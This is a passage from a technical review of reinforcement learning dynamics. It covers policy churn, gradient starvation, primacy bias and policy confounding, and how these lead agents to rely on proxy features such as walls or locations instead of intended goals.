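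Those agents chose continuous actions with separate policy and value networks, so their churn came from the policy's own updates. In a separate softmax policy, churn should fade with those updates, apart from Adam's rescaling. A shared trunk removes that limit because the critic's updates also cause churn in the policy. (The best-known figure for churn comes from a different kind of agent. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that the preferred action changed in about 10% of states after a single update of DQN, which has no separate policy and simply takes the action with the highest predicted value.)

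Raileanu and Fergus provide evidence that training a policy's network to predict values changes how the policy generalizes. Their algorithm, DAAC, uses separate networks for the policy and critic, but also trains the policy's network to predict advantages. A variant whose policy network predicted values instead did worse on new levels of four Procgen games, even though it had the same separate critic. Advantages are safer to predict because two views that differ only in decoration can have different values but the same advantages. The comparison covers whole training runs, so it doesn't show how much of the harm occurred late in training.

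PPG shows that a policy's features can change while its behavior stays nearly the same. During the auxiliary phase, a second output on the policy's network learns to predict returns, and its prediction error updates every layer below it. A penalty keeps the action probabilities in the stored states close to what they were before the phase, but they can change freely in other states. Even with the penalty, running the auxiliary phase too often lowered scores, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that each auxiliary phase interferes somewhat with the policy.

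In Langosco and colleagues' experiments on CoinRun, another Procgen platform game, the policy and critic also shared a trunk, so a shrinking policy gradient alone could not have frozen the agents' features.

### Whether separation helps

Cobbe and colleagues also trained PPO on Procgen with fully separate policy and value networks and no auxiliary phase. It did much worse than PPO with a shared network, and Raileanu and Fergus note that it made no visible progress on many of the games. They attribute this to the policy's gradient, which is sparse and noisy, while the value error gives a denser signal. If so, the policy's gradient is a poor signal for learning features even before it starts to shrink.

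Garcin and colleagues found the opposite on the same benchmark. Their separate networks scored higher than a shared one on both training levels and new levels, even when the shared network had four times as many parameters. The training schedules may explain part of the disagreement. They trained the separate critic for nine passes over each batch and the policy for one, while the shared network got three. That fits Cobbe and colleagues' finding that PPO's critic gets too little training, but neither experiment isolates the effect of the schedule.

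Whether sharing helps may also depend on how varied the data is. Raileanu and Fergus argue that value information makes a policy overfit, yet PPG is designed to feed it to the policy and generalizes well. Garcin and colleagues attribute this to the size of PPG's auxiliary batches, which combine 32 rounds of data. When they enlarged these batches, the policy's features gained value information and the scores rose. They conclude that value information helps when it holds across levels and hurts when it is specific to one.

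### What the two sets of features contain

Garcin and colleagues studied what the policy and critic each extract from an observation by comparing shared and separate networks in three algorithms, PPO, PPG and DCPG. DCPG, from *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is a variant of PPG that trains its critic on delayed targets. Their tests used all 16 Procgen games, with 200 training levels and 25 million steps per game, and four simulated-robot tasks with distracting videos in the background.

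At the end of training they collected a batch of trajectories, sampled 4,096 steps from it and estimated the mutual information between the features and four other quantities. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For PPO on Procgen, separating the networks changed the estimates as follows:

| What the features carry information about | Policy's features | Critic's features |
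|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return from this point on | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two consecutive observations | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

Each percentage compares a separate network's features with those of a shared network, so −20% doesn't mean that the policy's features lost information over time.

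Most of the pattern follows from what the policy and the critic each have to compute. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line. The smallest set of features that supports the best policy has two states, "accept" and "reject". These features show almost nothing about which part comes next, so they contain little information about consecutive observations. The critic needs to know how many parts remain, which depends on the level and links each state closely to the next.

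In the example, the policy also needs information that the critic doesn't, which qualifies the idea that the critic simply needs more. The critic's smallest set of features merges all states with the same value, even if one calls for accepting the part and the other for rejecting it. An agent with only those features can't inspect parts properly. Garcin and colleagues therefore argue that a single set of features will generally not be ideal for both the policy and the critic.

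The increase in value information in the policy's features is harder to explain, since no value error reaches the separate policy network. The critic might transfer the information through the advantages, or it might lead the policy to collect observations that contain more of it. One test is what fraction of the observations' value information the policy's features retain. This was 89.3% with the shared network and 90.1% with separate ones, a difference within the measurement error. The observations themselves contained more value information, which favors the explanation based on data collection. The corresponding fraction for level identity fell from 65.2% to 52.3%, so the separate policy network discarded more of the information that identifies a level.

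Measurements like these can therefore change even if the network doesn't, because the agent sees different observations. Detecting frozen features would require running old and new copies of the policy on the same observations.

The results also vary between algorithms. In PPG, where the auxiliary phase still passes value information to the policy, separating the policy and critic raised the fraction of level information in the policy's features from 70.0% to 75.5%. On Procgen, the PPO comparison changes both the training schedule and the architecture. The schedule can't fully explain the specialization, because Garcin and colleagues report the same kind on the robot tasks, where the separate policy and critic each had one pass.

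The agents were measured only at the end of training, so the results fit at least two histories. The policy's features might have stopped changing early while the critic's kept developing, or both sets might have kept changing and specialized because their objectives reward different information. The assembly-line argument predicts this specialization even if the gradient doesn't fade, so the table provides little evidence that the policy's features stopped changing.

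### Policies that lose their features

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tracked the features during training and found that they can deteriorate. They trained PPO on six Atari games and four simulated-robot tasks, with separate policy and critic networks. Their main measure was feature rank, the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of the variation in the network's last hidden layer. If the rank is very low, the network responds to different observations in almost the same way.

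The policy's feature rank declined in five of the six Atari games and in seven of the eight robot settings (four tasks, each with two types of artificial neuron). The agent's performance eventually collapsed in three Atari games and three robot tasks. Training longer on each batch made it collapse sooner.

The critic did not cause the policy's collapse. In the Atari game Phoenix, the policy collapsed while the critic's feature rank was still high. In most environments, the critic's rank dropped only after the policy had begun to fail and rewards had become rarer. The exception was Gravitar, a game with sparse rewards, where the critic's features collapsed first.

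The policy and critic diverge here, but not as the hypothesis predicts. A collapsed policy has high entropy because most neurons in its last hidden layer output zero for every observation, so it gives the same nearly uniform action probabilities in every state. It also plays badly in training, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes keeps its skills. More updates speed up the collapse, while the hypothesis attributes the policy's outdated features to too little effective updating.

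Moalla and colleagues show that PPO's clipping, which is meant to prevent such sudden changes, fails when the policy's features are poor. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at first, and has one working feature, equal to 1 in state x and 2 in state y. Updates in x that widen the logit gap there by 0.4 raise the favored action's probability from 0.50 to 0.60, a ratio of 1.20, which is just inside the usual clipping range. The same updates widen the gap in y by 0.8 and raise the probability there to 0.69, a ratio of 1.38, even if clipping has already stopped every update from samples of y.

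The researchers tried penalizing changes in the values entering the last hidden layer's neurons, which kept performance from collapsing in Phoenix and another Atari game, NameThisGame. Sharing the trunk with the critic also helped in those two games, where rewards are frequent, but was harmful in Gravitar. When the researchers hid 90% of the rewards in Phoenix, sharing became harmful there too. The critic's gradient can therefore either preserve the policy's features or help destroy them, depending on how much the critic can learn from the rewards.

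In Gaussian policies, near-certainty can itself cause learning problems. Grieco and colleagues study loss of plasticity, a trained network's reduced ability to learn something new, in PPO agents with continuous actions. Under some conditions on the gradients, they prove that the average size of a batch's gradient grows at least as fast as 1/σ as the policy's spread σ shrinks, though much of this increase can be noise. They also prove that the sharpest curvature of the objective grows like 1/σ², so if σ falls tenfold, the largest stable step size falls about a hundredfold. Such a policy may learn poorly because its updates are too large and erratic, so the claim that a near-deterministic policy's features freeze for lack of gradient has to be limited to softmax policies.

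### How to tell frozen features from drifting ones

Poor learning late in training can go with frozen, drifting or collapsed features. For softmax policies, these would look different in an experiment:

| Measurement | Frozen | Drifting | Collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features on a fixed set of observations | Barely change | Keep changing | Become nearly the same for every observation |
| Feature rank | Steady | May be steady | Very low |
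| Entropy in training | Low | Low | High |
| Reward in training | Steady | Steady | Falls sharply |
| Choices in unfamiliar states | Stay the same | May change | Nearly the same in every state |

Entropy and reward don't show whether the policy's features are frozen or drifting, because entropy can stay low and reward steady in either case. One can test this by saving a copy of the agent when its entropy first becomes low, continuing training, and comparing the two versions on the same familiar and unfamiliar observations.

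A second run could show whether the critic causes any drift in the features. From the saved copy onward, it would block the critic's gradient from the shared trunk but let the critic's output layer keep learning. Cobbe and colleagues used a similar block in a single-network version of PPG, which stopped value gradients at the trunk during the policy phase and scored almost as well as the two-network version. If the features moved only in the run without the block, the critic would be the cause. If they moved in both runs, the likelier causes would be noise, the entropy bonus or states in which the policy was not yet near-deterministic.

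If the features barely moved in either run, the vanished advantage would be only one possible explanation. Another is gradient starvation, in which features that a network already relies on reduce the gradient for learning others. This can happen even in a network with no critic.

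## How features learned early keep control of the policy

Gradient starvation begins when one feature is enough to make a network's output confident and correct. The examples that contain this feature then produce almost no gradient, even if they also contain a second feature that would be just as good a guide. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for frequent features that slow the learning of rarer ones. (Confusingly, *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the same name for groups of answers with identical rewards.)

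*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens in a classifier with two classes and two features of unequal strength whose learning is linked. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is a linear function of its parameters, trained with cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label.

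In one experiment, an ordinary network had to separate two classes of points on a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that depended on both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. With this change, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, even though its boundary ran very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimizer and the usual regularization methods did not change this.

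Pezeshki and colleagues also discuss a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that learns to follow the arrows gets every position in the book right and then stops learning, although the book contains plenty of information about how to play chess.

### A proxy three times as strong

Take again the agent that sees the corridor as an image and trains with the coin always next to the right-hand wall. The wall is the proxy and the coin is the intended feature. The wall has a strength of 3 and the coin a strength of 1, meaning that the wall's input to the policy's output layer is three times as large. The logit for moving right instead of left is

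z = 3w₁ + w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on the wall and the coin. Both start at zero.

Each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to its feature's strength, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. The wall's input is also three times as large, so its contribution to the logit is nine times the coin's. When the logit reaches 5, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and the wall supplies 4.5 of the 5. Without the wall, the coin would have had to supply all of it. The policy now moves right 99.3% of the time and its gradient is 38 times smaller than at the start. Further training would not change the nine-to-one split, because every update moves the weights in the same direction. (Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem would count two features that always agree as one, so this is a limiting case of what they describe.)

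If the coin is at the left-hand end, the logit for moving toward it is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the probability of that move is 0.018. The factor p(1−p) that scales the policy's gradient is also about 0.018, 14 times smaller than when both moves are equally likely.

A linear critic with the same two features learns them in the same proportions. If it learns to predict a value of 1 for a square next to both a wall and a coin, it predicts 0.9 for the wall alone and 0.1 for the coin alone. The first time the agent reaches a wall with no coin and earns nothing, the critic's error is 0.9, almost as large as it was at the start of training.

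| Factor that scales the update | Start of training | After training | First conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: p(1−p) | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.018 |
| Classifier with cross-entropy loss: 1−p | 0.5 | 0.007 | 0.98 |
| Critic: size of the error | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

The middle row shows a classifier, which is the same network trained by being told the correct move in each corridor. Its gradient fades when it is confident and right, as the policy's does, but is nearly at its maximum when it is confident and wrong. The policy's gradient is small in both cases because a policy learns only from the actions it tries. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) proves a similar result for a language model that can succeed, fail or fall back on a safe response with a smaller reward. As any one outcome becomes certain, including failure, the gradient is at most a constant times the probability of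 the other two. Starvation is therefore harder to undo in a policy than in the classifiers for which Pezeshki and colleagues defined it.

### If training never separates the features

The critic does better than the policy only if the agent encounters a wall without a coin, or a coin away from the wall, during training. Otherwise, nothing in the data distinguishes the two features. The critic keeps predicting 0.9 for the wall alone however long it trains, because its predictions for the states the agent visits are already correct.

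In a test corridor with the coin at the left, policy and critic then both favor the wall, so they don't disagree. For the critic to respond to the coin while the policy follows the wall, either training must separate the two at least occasionally, or policy and critic must have learned different features for some other reason. (Whether training separates two features can also change over time, since a settled policy can create new correlations in its own data.)

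### Rare conflicts

If every corridor after that point had the coin at the left, the policy would recover fairly quickly. With time measured as the step size times the number of updates, and a gap of 1 between the two actions' values, the policy took 15.8 units to become confident and would take 6.3 to get from a logit of −4 back to even odds.

If only one corridor in 100 has the coin at the left, the policy becomes less likely to move toward it, because the other 99 still increase the weight on the wall. At first, those 99 push the logit for that move down about 30 times as hard as the conflicts push it up. Over the next 260 units, the probability of moving toward the coin in a conflict falls from 1.8% to about 0.2%. The logit would start to rise only after more than a million units.

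A critic for which one state in 100 is a bare wall does much better, with its prediction for the wall alone falling from 0.9 to 0.09 in the same 260 units. A linear critic trained with squared error learns the difference between wall and coin at a rate that does not depend on how well it has already learned what they have in common. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that models trained with squared error are more robust because they lack gradient starvation.

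The policy now heads for a wall to which the critic assigns almost no value, which is the disagreement the hypothesis predicts. A classifier trained on the same mixture would start correcting itself immediately, because the conflicts would push its logit up nearly twice as hard as the other examples pushed it down. The policy's failure therefore depends on the factor p(1−p) as well as on the rarity of the conflicts.

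This example leaves out the entropy bonus and advantage normalization, and its agent has only two features, both fixed in advance. Trained agents can respond better to rare conflicts than this one does. Langosco and colleagues found that misgeneralization in CoinRun became less common when they randomized the coin's position in 2% of the training levels.

### Recovering a starved feature

If the training data does separate the features, a starved feature may be recoverable. Pezeshki and colleagues tested this by training networks to tell low digits from high ones in handwritten images that they had colored red or green. Color matched the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Ordinary training gave a test accuracy of 23.7%, well below chance. Adding a penalty on the square of the logits, which they call spectral decoupling, raised it to 68.4%. A network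 that never saw the colors reached 73%.

The penalized network still learned the color. When the researchers removed the digits and left only the color, both networks scored 9.4%, but the ordinary one was completely confident in its wrong answers and the penalized one was not. The penalty had kept the network from becoming so confident about color that it stopped learning shape. Unlike the gradient of an entropy bonus, the gradient of this penalty does not contain the factor p(1−p), so it stays large when the network is nearly certain. The researchers tuned all the methods they compared on the test environment, so the accuracies are optimistic.

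The penalty would not help the agent in the corridor if the coin were always next to the wall. Every example would still change the two weights in the same proportion, and the penalty would only shrink both.

Networks may also rely less on simple shortcuts when they are trained on more data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats supervised learning as finding the shortest combined description of a rule and the data that the rule leaves unexplained. A more complex feature takes longer to describe, so it shortens the total only if it explains enough additional data. The theory therefore predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the training set grows, and networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark followed the predicted sequence. More data can make a network worse if the complex feature is itself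 unreliable.

### Agents trained on one goal and then another

Brown and Young provide the most direct test of whether a reinforcement learning agent keeps its early preferences. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes in which each square was a wall with probability 0.2. An agent earned 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step, and episodes lasted at most 200 steps. The 12 possible goals combined three colors (black, red and blue) with four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The agents saw each maze as an image and trained with PPO for 3 million steps per goal.

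Brown and Young first trained one agent on each of the 12 goals. They then trained a copy of every agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 more. Their analysis of preferences uses these 108 agents. To fit a predictive model, they added 190 agents, for a total of 298. The mazes used to train these additional agents sometimes contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward.

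Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first. The objects included a new color and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent faced each pair in 100 episodes.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one object over the other. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, averaged over the 298 agents. Nothing in training had required the agents to have consistent preferences between objects they had never seen together.

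Shape usually influenced the agents more than color. The cross had the largest effect of any feature, and black, which was also the color of the walls, had the smallest. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds.

Agents also kept preferences they had learned early. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds much more strongly than an agent trained only on the red cross. Across all the two-stage agents without distractors, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in matched agents never trained on them.

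If the goals in the two training stages shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and inhibited its preference for the new feature. For example, an agent that had learned to pursue a red object of another shape and then trained on red crosses came to prefer red more strongly, but its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained on red crosses from the start. Gradient starvation would predict this, since an agent that already pursues red objects finds red crosses without learning their shape.

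### Training as projection

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, reproduces most of these patterns with ten hidden numbers per agent, w, and one matrix, S, that all the agents share. The matrix describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how much the agents confuse one feature with another. If φ lists the features of an object, its value to the agent is v = φ · Sw, and the agent pursues it with probability σ(v), where σ turns a logit into a probability. When the goal is the only object in the maze, training changes w along the gradient

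(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ

The first factor comes from an entropy bonus with weight τ, which stops the change at v = 1/τ. The middle factor is p(1−p).

Every update for a given goal points in the same direction, Sᵀφ, so with enough training w moves straight to the nearest point where the goal's value is 1/τ. This is a projection onto a hyperplane in ten dimensions. Training on a second goal projects w from where the first goal left it, and any part of w that doesn't affect the second goal's value stays the same.

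A simplified case shows how this produces persistence, strengthening and inhibition. Suppose all features are equally strong, the agent doesn't confuse them, w starts at zero and the target value is 1. These are the resulting values of each feature:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
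| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the third row, red already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage begins, so the red cross needs only another 0.5 to reach the target. Red and cross each gain 0.25, which leaves cross with half its value in the first row. Reversing the order of the goals swaps the values of cross and diamond.

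When the features have unequal strengths, they split the value as the wall and the coin did. In the fitted model, training from zero on a red cross assigns about two thirds of the value to the cross shape and one third to red.

In this model, the factor σ(1−σ) affects how fast w moves but not where it stops. The fitted τ is 0.70, so training stops at a value of 1.43 and a probability of 81%. At that point σ(1−σ) is 0.16, more than half its maximum of 0.25. The gradient is zero because the goal has reached its target value, not because the policy has become nearly certain. The fitted τ mainly reflects how reliably the agents reached objects in the tests, so it doesn't measure how deterministic their individual moves were. Still, early preferences can persist in this model without σ(1−σ) making the gradient vanish.

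### How much the order matters

Brown and Young compared their full model with a version that ignores training order, as if the agent had trained on both of its goals at once. This version did nearly as well, with a prediction loss of 0.153 compared with 0.151 for the full model, and it predicted the agent's preferred object 87.1% of the time instead of 87.7%. A version that used only the last training stage did much worse, with a loss of 0.204 and an accuracy of 77.3%. Random guessing had a loss of 0.368.

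The agents' preferences therefore depend on their whole training history, but the goal trained first has little extra influence. This counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, in which a policy keeps the first features it learns and later training hardly changes them. The learning curves also count against it, because performance often dropped when the goal changed but recovered quickly.

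The comparison may understate the effect of order because some of the 298 agents trained in only one stage, so order could not affect them. When the researchers fitted the models to single-stage agents and used them to predict two-stage ones, the full model's lead grew, with a loss of 0.185 compared with 0.202. They also compared pairs of agents trained on the same two goals in opposite orders, and found clear differences only when the goals shared a feature.

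Each agent had a single random seed, so a preference in any one of them could be an accident of that run, but patterns across many agents are more reliable. The policy and critic shared a convolutional trunk, so the critic's gradient could change the policy's features throughout training. Brown and Young did not examine the critic's predictions, so we can't tell from their results whether the critic kept the same early preferences as the policy.

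### Early experience in other kinds of agent

Early experience can also have lasting effects in agents to which the softmax calculation doesn't apply. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) call this the primacy bias in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and define it as overfitting to early experience in a way that damages later learning. They let a SAC agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, updated it 100,000 times on those steps, and then trained it normally. The agent still had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

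In another experiment, Nikishin and colleagues gave the data that a failing agent had collected to a newly initialized one, which learned quickly, so the agent's later experience was not the cause of its failure. They then periodically reset some or all of an agent's layers while keeping its stored experience, which raised SAC's average score on a set of robot tasks from 501 to 656. Resets also helped SPR, an Atari agent that has no separate policy and chooses actions by their predicted values.

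For DrQ, an actor-critic agent that learns robot tasks from images, resetting the critic helped more than resetting the policy in most tasks. The opposite would be more likely if outdated features were mainly a problem in the policy. However, the layers that process DrQ's images learn only from the critic's error, so the critic also affects the image features the policy receives.

The primacy bias also has a different cause from the one in the hypothesis. It gets worse when the agent makes more updates per step of experience. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers now attribute it less to early overfitting and more to measurable changes in the network, such as dead neurons, growing weights and features that collapse into fewer dimensions.

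Resetting doesn't always solve the problem. *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) reports a small experiment in which a SAC agent still overfitted to its early data after several resets. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) instead increase the effective learning rate during training, so that the network starts changing its features again. This improved results on several kinds of problem, including reinforcement learning. If larger steps are enough to replace old features, the later data must still contain a usable signal. For a near-deterministic softmax policy, larger steps would magnify the noise along with any signal.

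### Language models

In language models, the features that persist may have been learned before reinforcement learning. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared several publicly available models with the models they were trained from. They approximated each trained model linearly around its starting point and measured the KL divergence between the approximation's predictions and the trained model's. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for models trained by reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two models trained on written examples. Internal features had also changed much less in the models trained by reinforcement learning, which are close to the linear case that Pezeshki and colleagues' theorem assumes.

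A smaller experiment suggests that earlier training can slow later learning. Nguyen and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it further with GRPO, rewarding correct answers. The more imbalanced the first dataset was, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits in the second stage and the fewer of its parameters changed.

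They also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model separately on easier and harder math problems. Its reward rose on the easier problems but hardly at all on the harder ones. Yet training on the harder problems increased the share of olympiad problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 68.8% to 69.9%, while training on the easier ones lowered it to 66.4%. With four times as much training on the harder problems, the model solved more of the problems it had previously failed to solve, but could no longer solve some that it had solved before.

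Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress on hard problems to the model's reliance on its existing features. Groups with identical rewards could also explain part of the slow progress. Because GRPO has no critic, these experiments can't show whether a critic would have learned features that the policy did not.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested whether later training changes the opinions a language model expresses by asking models about topics such as immigration at many points during training. The first stage, in which models imitate written answers, changed these opinions quickly. In one model, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of that stage. The second stage, in which models learn from people's preferences between pairs of answers, usually changed them less. With PPO, the probability of a supportive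 answer about immigration rose by 0.11.

Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data rather than to early learning resisting later training. The preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same opinions, so they provide little training signal for changing the model's opinions. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers expressed clearly different opinions, the second stage changed the models' opinions.

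## How a settled policy creates new misleading correlations

Brown and Young's agents carried old preferences into later training. A policy can also start relying on a misleading feature late in training, after it has learned the right one. Once an agent takes the same route every time, a feature that is generally unrelated to reward can predict reward perfectly along that route. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding.

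They give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It takes a corridor to the coffee machine and enters the printer room only when someone wants copies. One day something blocks the corridor, so the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a copy of a paper. In its experience, being in the printer room had always meant that someone wanted copies, but this was true only because of the route the robot had chosen.

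### The Frozen T-Maze

Their main test is a small maze with a green goal and a purple goal at the far end. A signal in the starting cell shows which goal is correct. The agent earns 1 for reaching the correct goal, loses 1 for the wrong one and loses 0.1 per step. It always observes its location but sees the signal only at the start, so its network also receives a stack of past observations as a memory.

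At first the agent needs to remember the signal, because it may wander into either half of the maze whichever signal it saw. Suppose it then settles on the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one. Whenever it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green, so the policy can pick the right goal from its location alone. (Other routes are just as short. The shortcut works only if the routes for the two signals don't overlap.)

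Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which slides the agent between the upper and lower paths. An agent could reach the same cells with the same signal in the original maze, but a settled agent no longer does. The return in the icy maze at first rose with the training return, then fell as the agents committed to their paths.

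Suau and colleagues tested whether the policy was still using the signal by switching only the signal in its observations and measuring how much its action probabilities changed. Before training, the switch had almost no effect. After 10,000 steps, it had a large effect in the top right-hand cell, near the goals. The effect there was weaker after 30,000 steps and gone after 100,000, by which time the signal influenced only the agent's choice of path at the start.

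The hypothesis assumes the opposite order, with the policy keeping an early proxy while better features develop elsewhere. Here the policy learned the right feature early and stopped using it later. So a finished policy that follows a proxy may not have learned that proxy early.

### Representations that work only on familiar paths

In this analysis, a representation is the set of observed variables that the agent keeps. It is Markov if, in every state, it predicts the reward and the next representation as well as the full set of variables would. In the maze, the smallest Markov representation is the initial signal and the current location. A representation is π-Markov if it predicts as well as the full set in the states that the policy π visits, for the actions that π takes. Once the agent has settled on its two paths, location alone is π-Markov from the second cell onward.

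Formally, a policy confounds a representation if the representation's predictions of reward or of what comes next differ between observing a situation under that policy and creating the situation by intervention. For example, a settled agent that arrives at the green goal always receives a reward of 1, but if an experimenter places the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward can be 1 or −1. Suau and colleagues prove that a policy confounds any π-Markov representation that uses only some of the variables in a smallest Markov representation.

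A π-Markov representation can also include variables that are irrelevant to the task. In a game with a fixed start and no randomness, a settled agent is always in the same place at a given time on the timer, so the policy could choose every action from the timer alone.

Strictly, the definition rules out this shortcut for a softmax policy, because the policy eventually visits every state the agent can reach, and the representation has to suffice in all of them. But as the policy approaches certainty, the cases where the shortcut fails become so rare that they hardly affect training.

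### Broader experience as a remedy

Suau and colleagues used two more gridworlds. In Key2Door, the agent collects a key at one end of a corridor and opens a door at the other. During training it always starts near the key, but in the test it starts near the door without the key. In Diversion, the shortest route runs along the top row of a two-row grid, so an agent with a settled policy can ignore the part of its observation that shows the row. The test forces the agent into the bottom row. Nothing is hidden from the agent in Diversion, so policy confounding doesn't require a task that depends on memory.

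In all three environments, PPO's test return, averaged over 10 random seeds, rose and then fell. DQN, which learns action values from a stored buffer of past experience, kept performing optimally in the test versions long after it converged. Its buffer held 100,000 steps from many earlier policies, including some that had wandered. When the researchers cut the buffer to the latest 10,000 steps, DQN's test performance also declined.

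Random actions sometimes compensated for narrow data. DQN normally stopped exploring after 20,000 steps. When it kept taking a random action 10% of the time, even the agent with the small buffer did well on the icy maze. PPO also kept its test performance there when a random action replaced the chosen one 20% of the time. Random actions helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door.

The layout of Key2Door suggests a reason. An agent that usually moves the right way almost never reaches the door without the key, because it would have to miss the key and then walk the whole corridor in the wrong direction. In a later version of the task, even a policy that takes the best action 80% of the time lacks the key on only 0.3% of its visits to the cell beside the door. Randomness at each step therefore produces little experience of the situation in the test.

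Starting episodes from more varied states deals with this more directly. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch et al., 2024) describes a cross-shaped world in which the agent must reach the center. Each of the four training versions has its own background color and starts the agent on a different arm. An agent that always goes straight to the center sees each color with only one correct action, so color predicts the action perfectly. If it first moves between the arms, it sees each color with every correct action, and the correlation disappears. The paper's method, Explore-Go, begins each episode with a period of pure exploration. An earlier paper on the method, *Explore-Go* (2024), reports much better test performance in this world but mixed results on Procgen.

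Agents in more complex environments can also fail when they start from states outside their usual trajectories. In *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) trained 160 agents to control simulated robots and had each one take over from another agent partway through a successful run. PPO agents controlling a humanoid robot failed on 3.9% of states from their own runs and 81.6% of states from other PPO agents' runs. With a four-legged robot, which is harder to tip over, the rates were 1.0% and 3.5%.

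Suau and colleagues count this as a simple form of policy confounding, since a settled agent may rely on features of its own posture. But the agents could also have failed because the other agents' postures were new to them, even if they hadn't learned a misleading correlation. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Broader experience helped in either case. Lan and colleagues restarted some training episodes from states the agent had visited earlier in training, which reduced SAC agents' failure rate on other SAC agents' humanoid runs from 38.0% to 5.8%.

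### Advantages when the critic overlooks the key

If a settled policy keeps reinforcing its own behavior, smaller updates might slow the process. Suau (2025) investigated this using a version of Key2Door in which the agent can observe whether it has the key. The agent receives a reward of 1 for opening the door with the key, 0 for reaching the door without it, and −0.01 for each step.

Suppose the critic sees only the agent's location. At location 6, next to the door, it has to give the same prediction with and without the key. Suau calculated the advantages for five policies that take the best action with different probabilities:

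| Probability of the best action | Visits to location 6 with the key | Right, with key | Right, without key | Left, without key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83.2% | +0.305 | −0.695 | −0.657 |
| 0.6 | 93.1% | +0.118 | −0.882 | −0.608 |
| 0.7 | 98.2% | +0.040 | −0.960 | −0.456 |
| 0.8 | 99.7% | +0.015 | −0.985 | −0.321 |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | +0.006 | −0.994 | −0.235 |

As the policy improves, the advantage of moving right with the key falls from 0.305 to 0.006, although the action value stays at 1. The advantage of moving right without the key becomes more negative, although the action value stays at 0.

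Suau's theorem explains both changes. It extends the simple advantage identity to a critic whose features, Φ(s), are the same for several different states:

A(s,a) = (1 − P(s,a | Φ(s))) × (Q(s,a) − Q̃)

P(s,a | Φ(s)) is the probability of this state and action, given the features. Q̃ is the average value of all other state-action pairs that share those features, weighted by how often they occur. The proof is the same as before, except that the average now runs over states as well as actions.

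For the policy in the first row, the agent has the key and moves right on 0.832 × 0.5 = 41.6% of its visits to location 6. The other combinations have an average value of 0.477. The advantage is the other combinations' share of visits times the gap in value, or 0.584 × 0.523 = 0.305, as in the table. At 0.9, this combination accounts for about 90% of visits and the others are nearly as valuable, so both factors are small.

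Suau argues that the advantage function counteracts policy confounding by giving less weight to common combinations and more to rare ones. The reduction is large, but the increase is too small to make up for how rarely the rare combinations occur. Between the first and fourth rows, the advantage of moving right without the key grows in magnitude by a factor of 1.4, while the share of visits in which this happens falls from 8.4% to 0.06%. These samples therefore have about a hundred times less total weight under the better policy.

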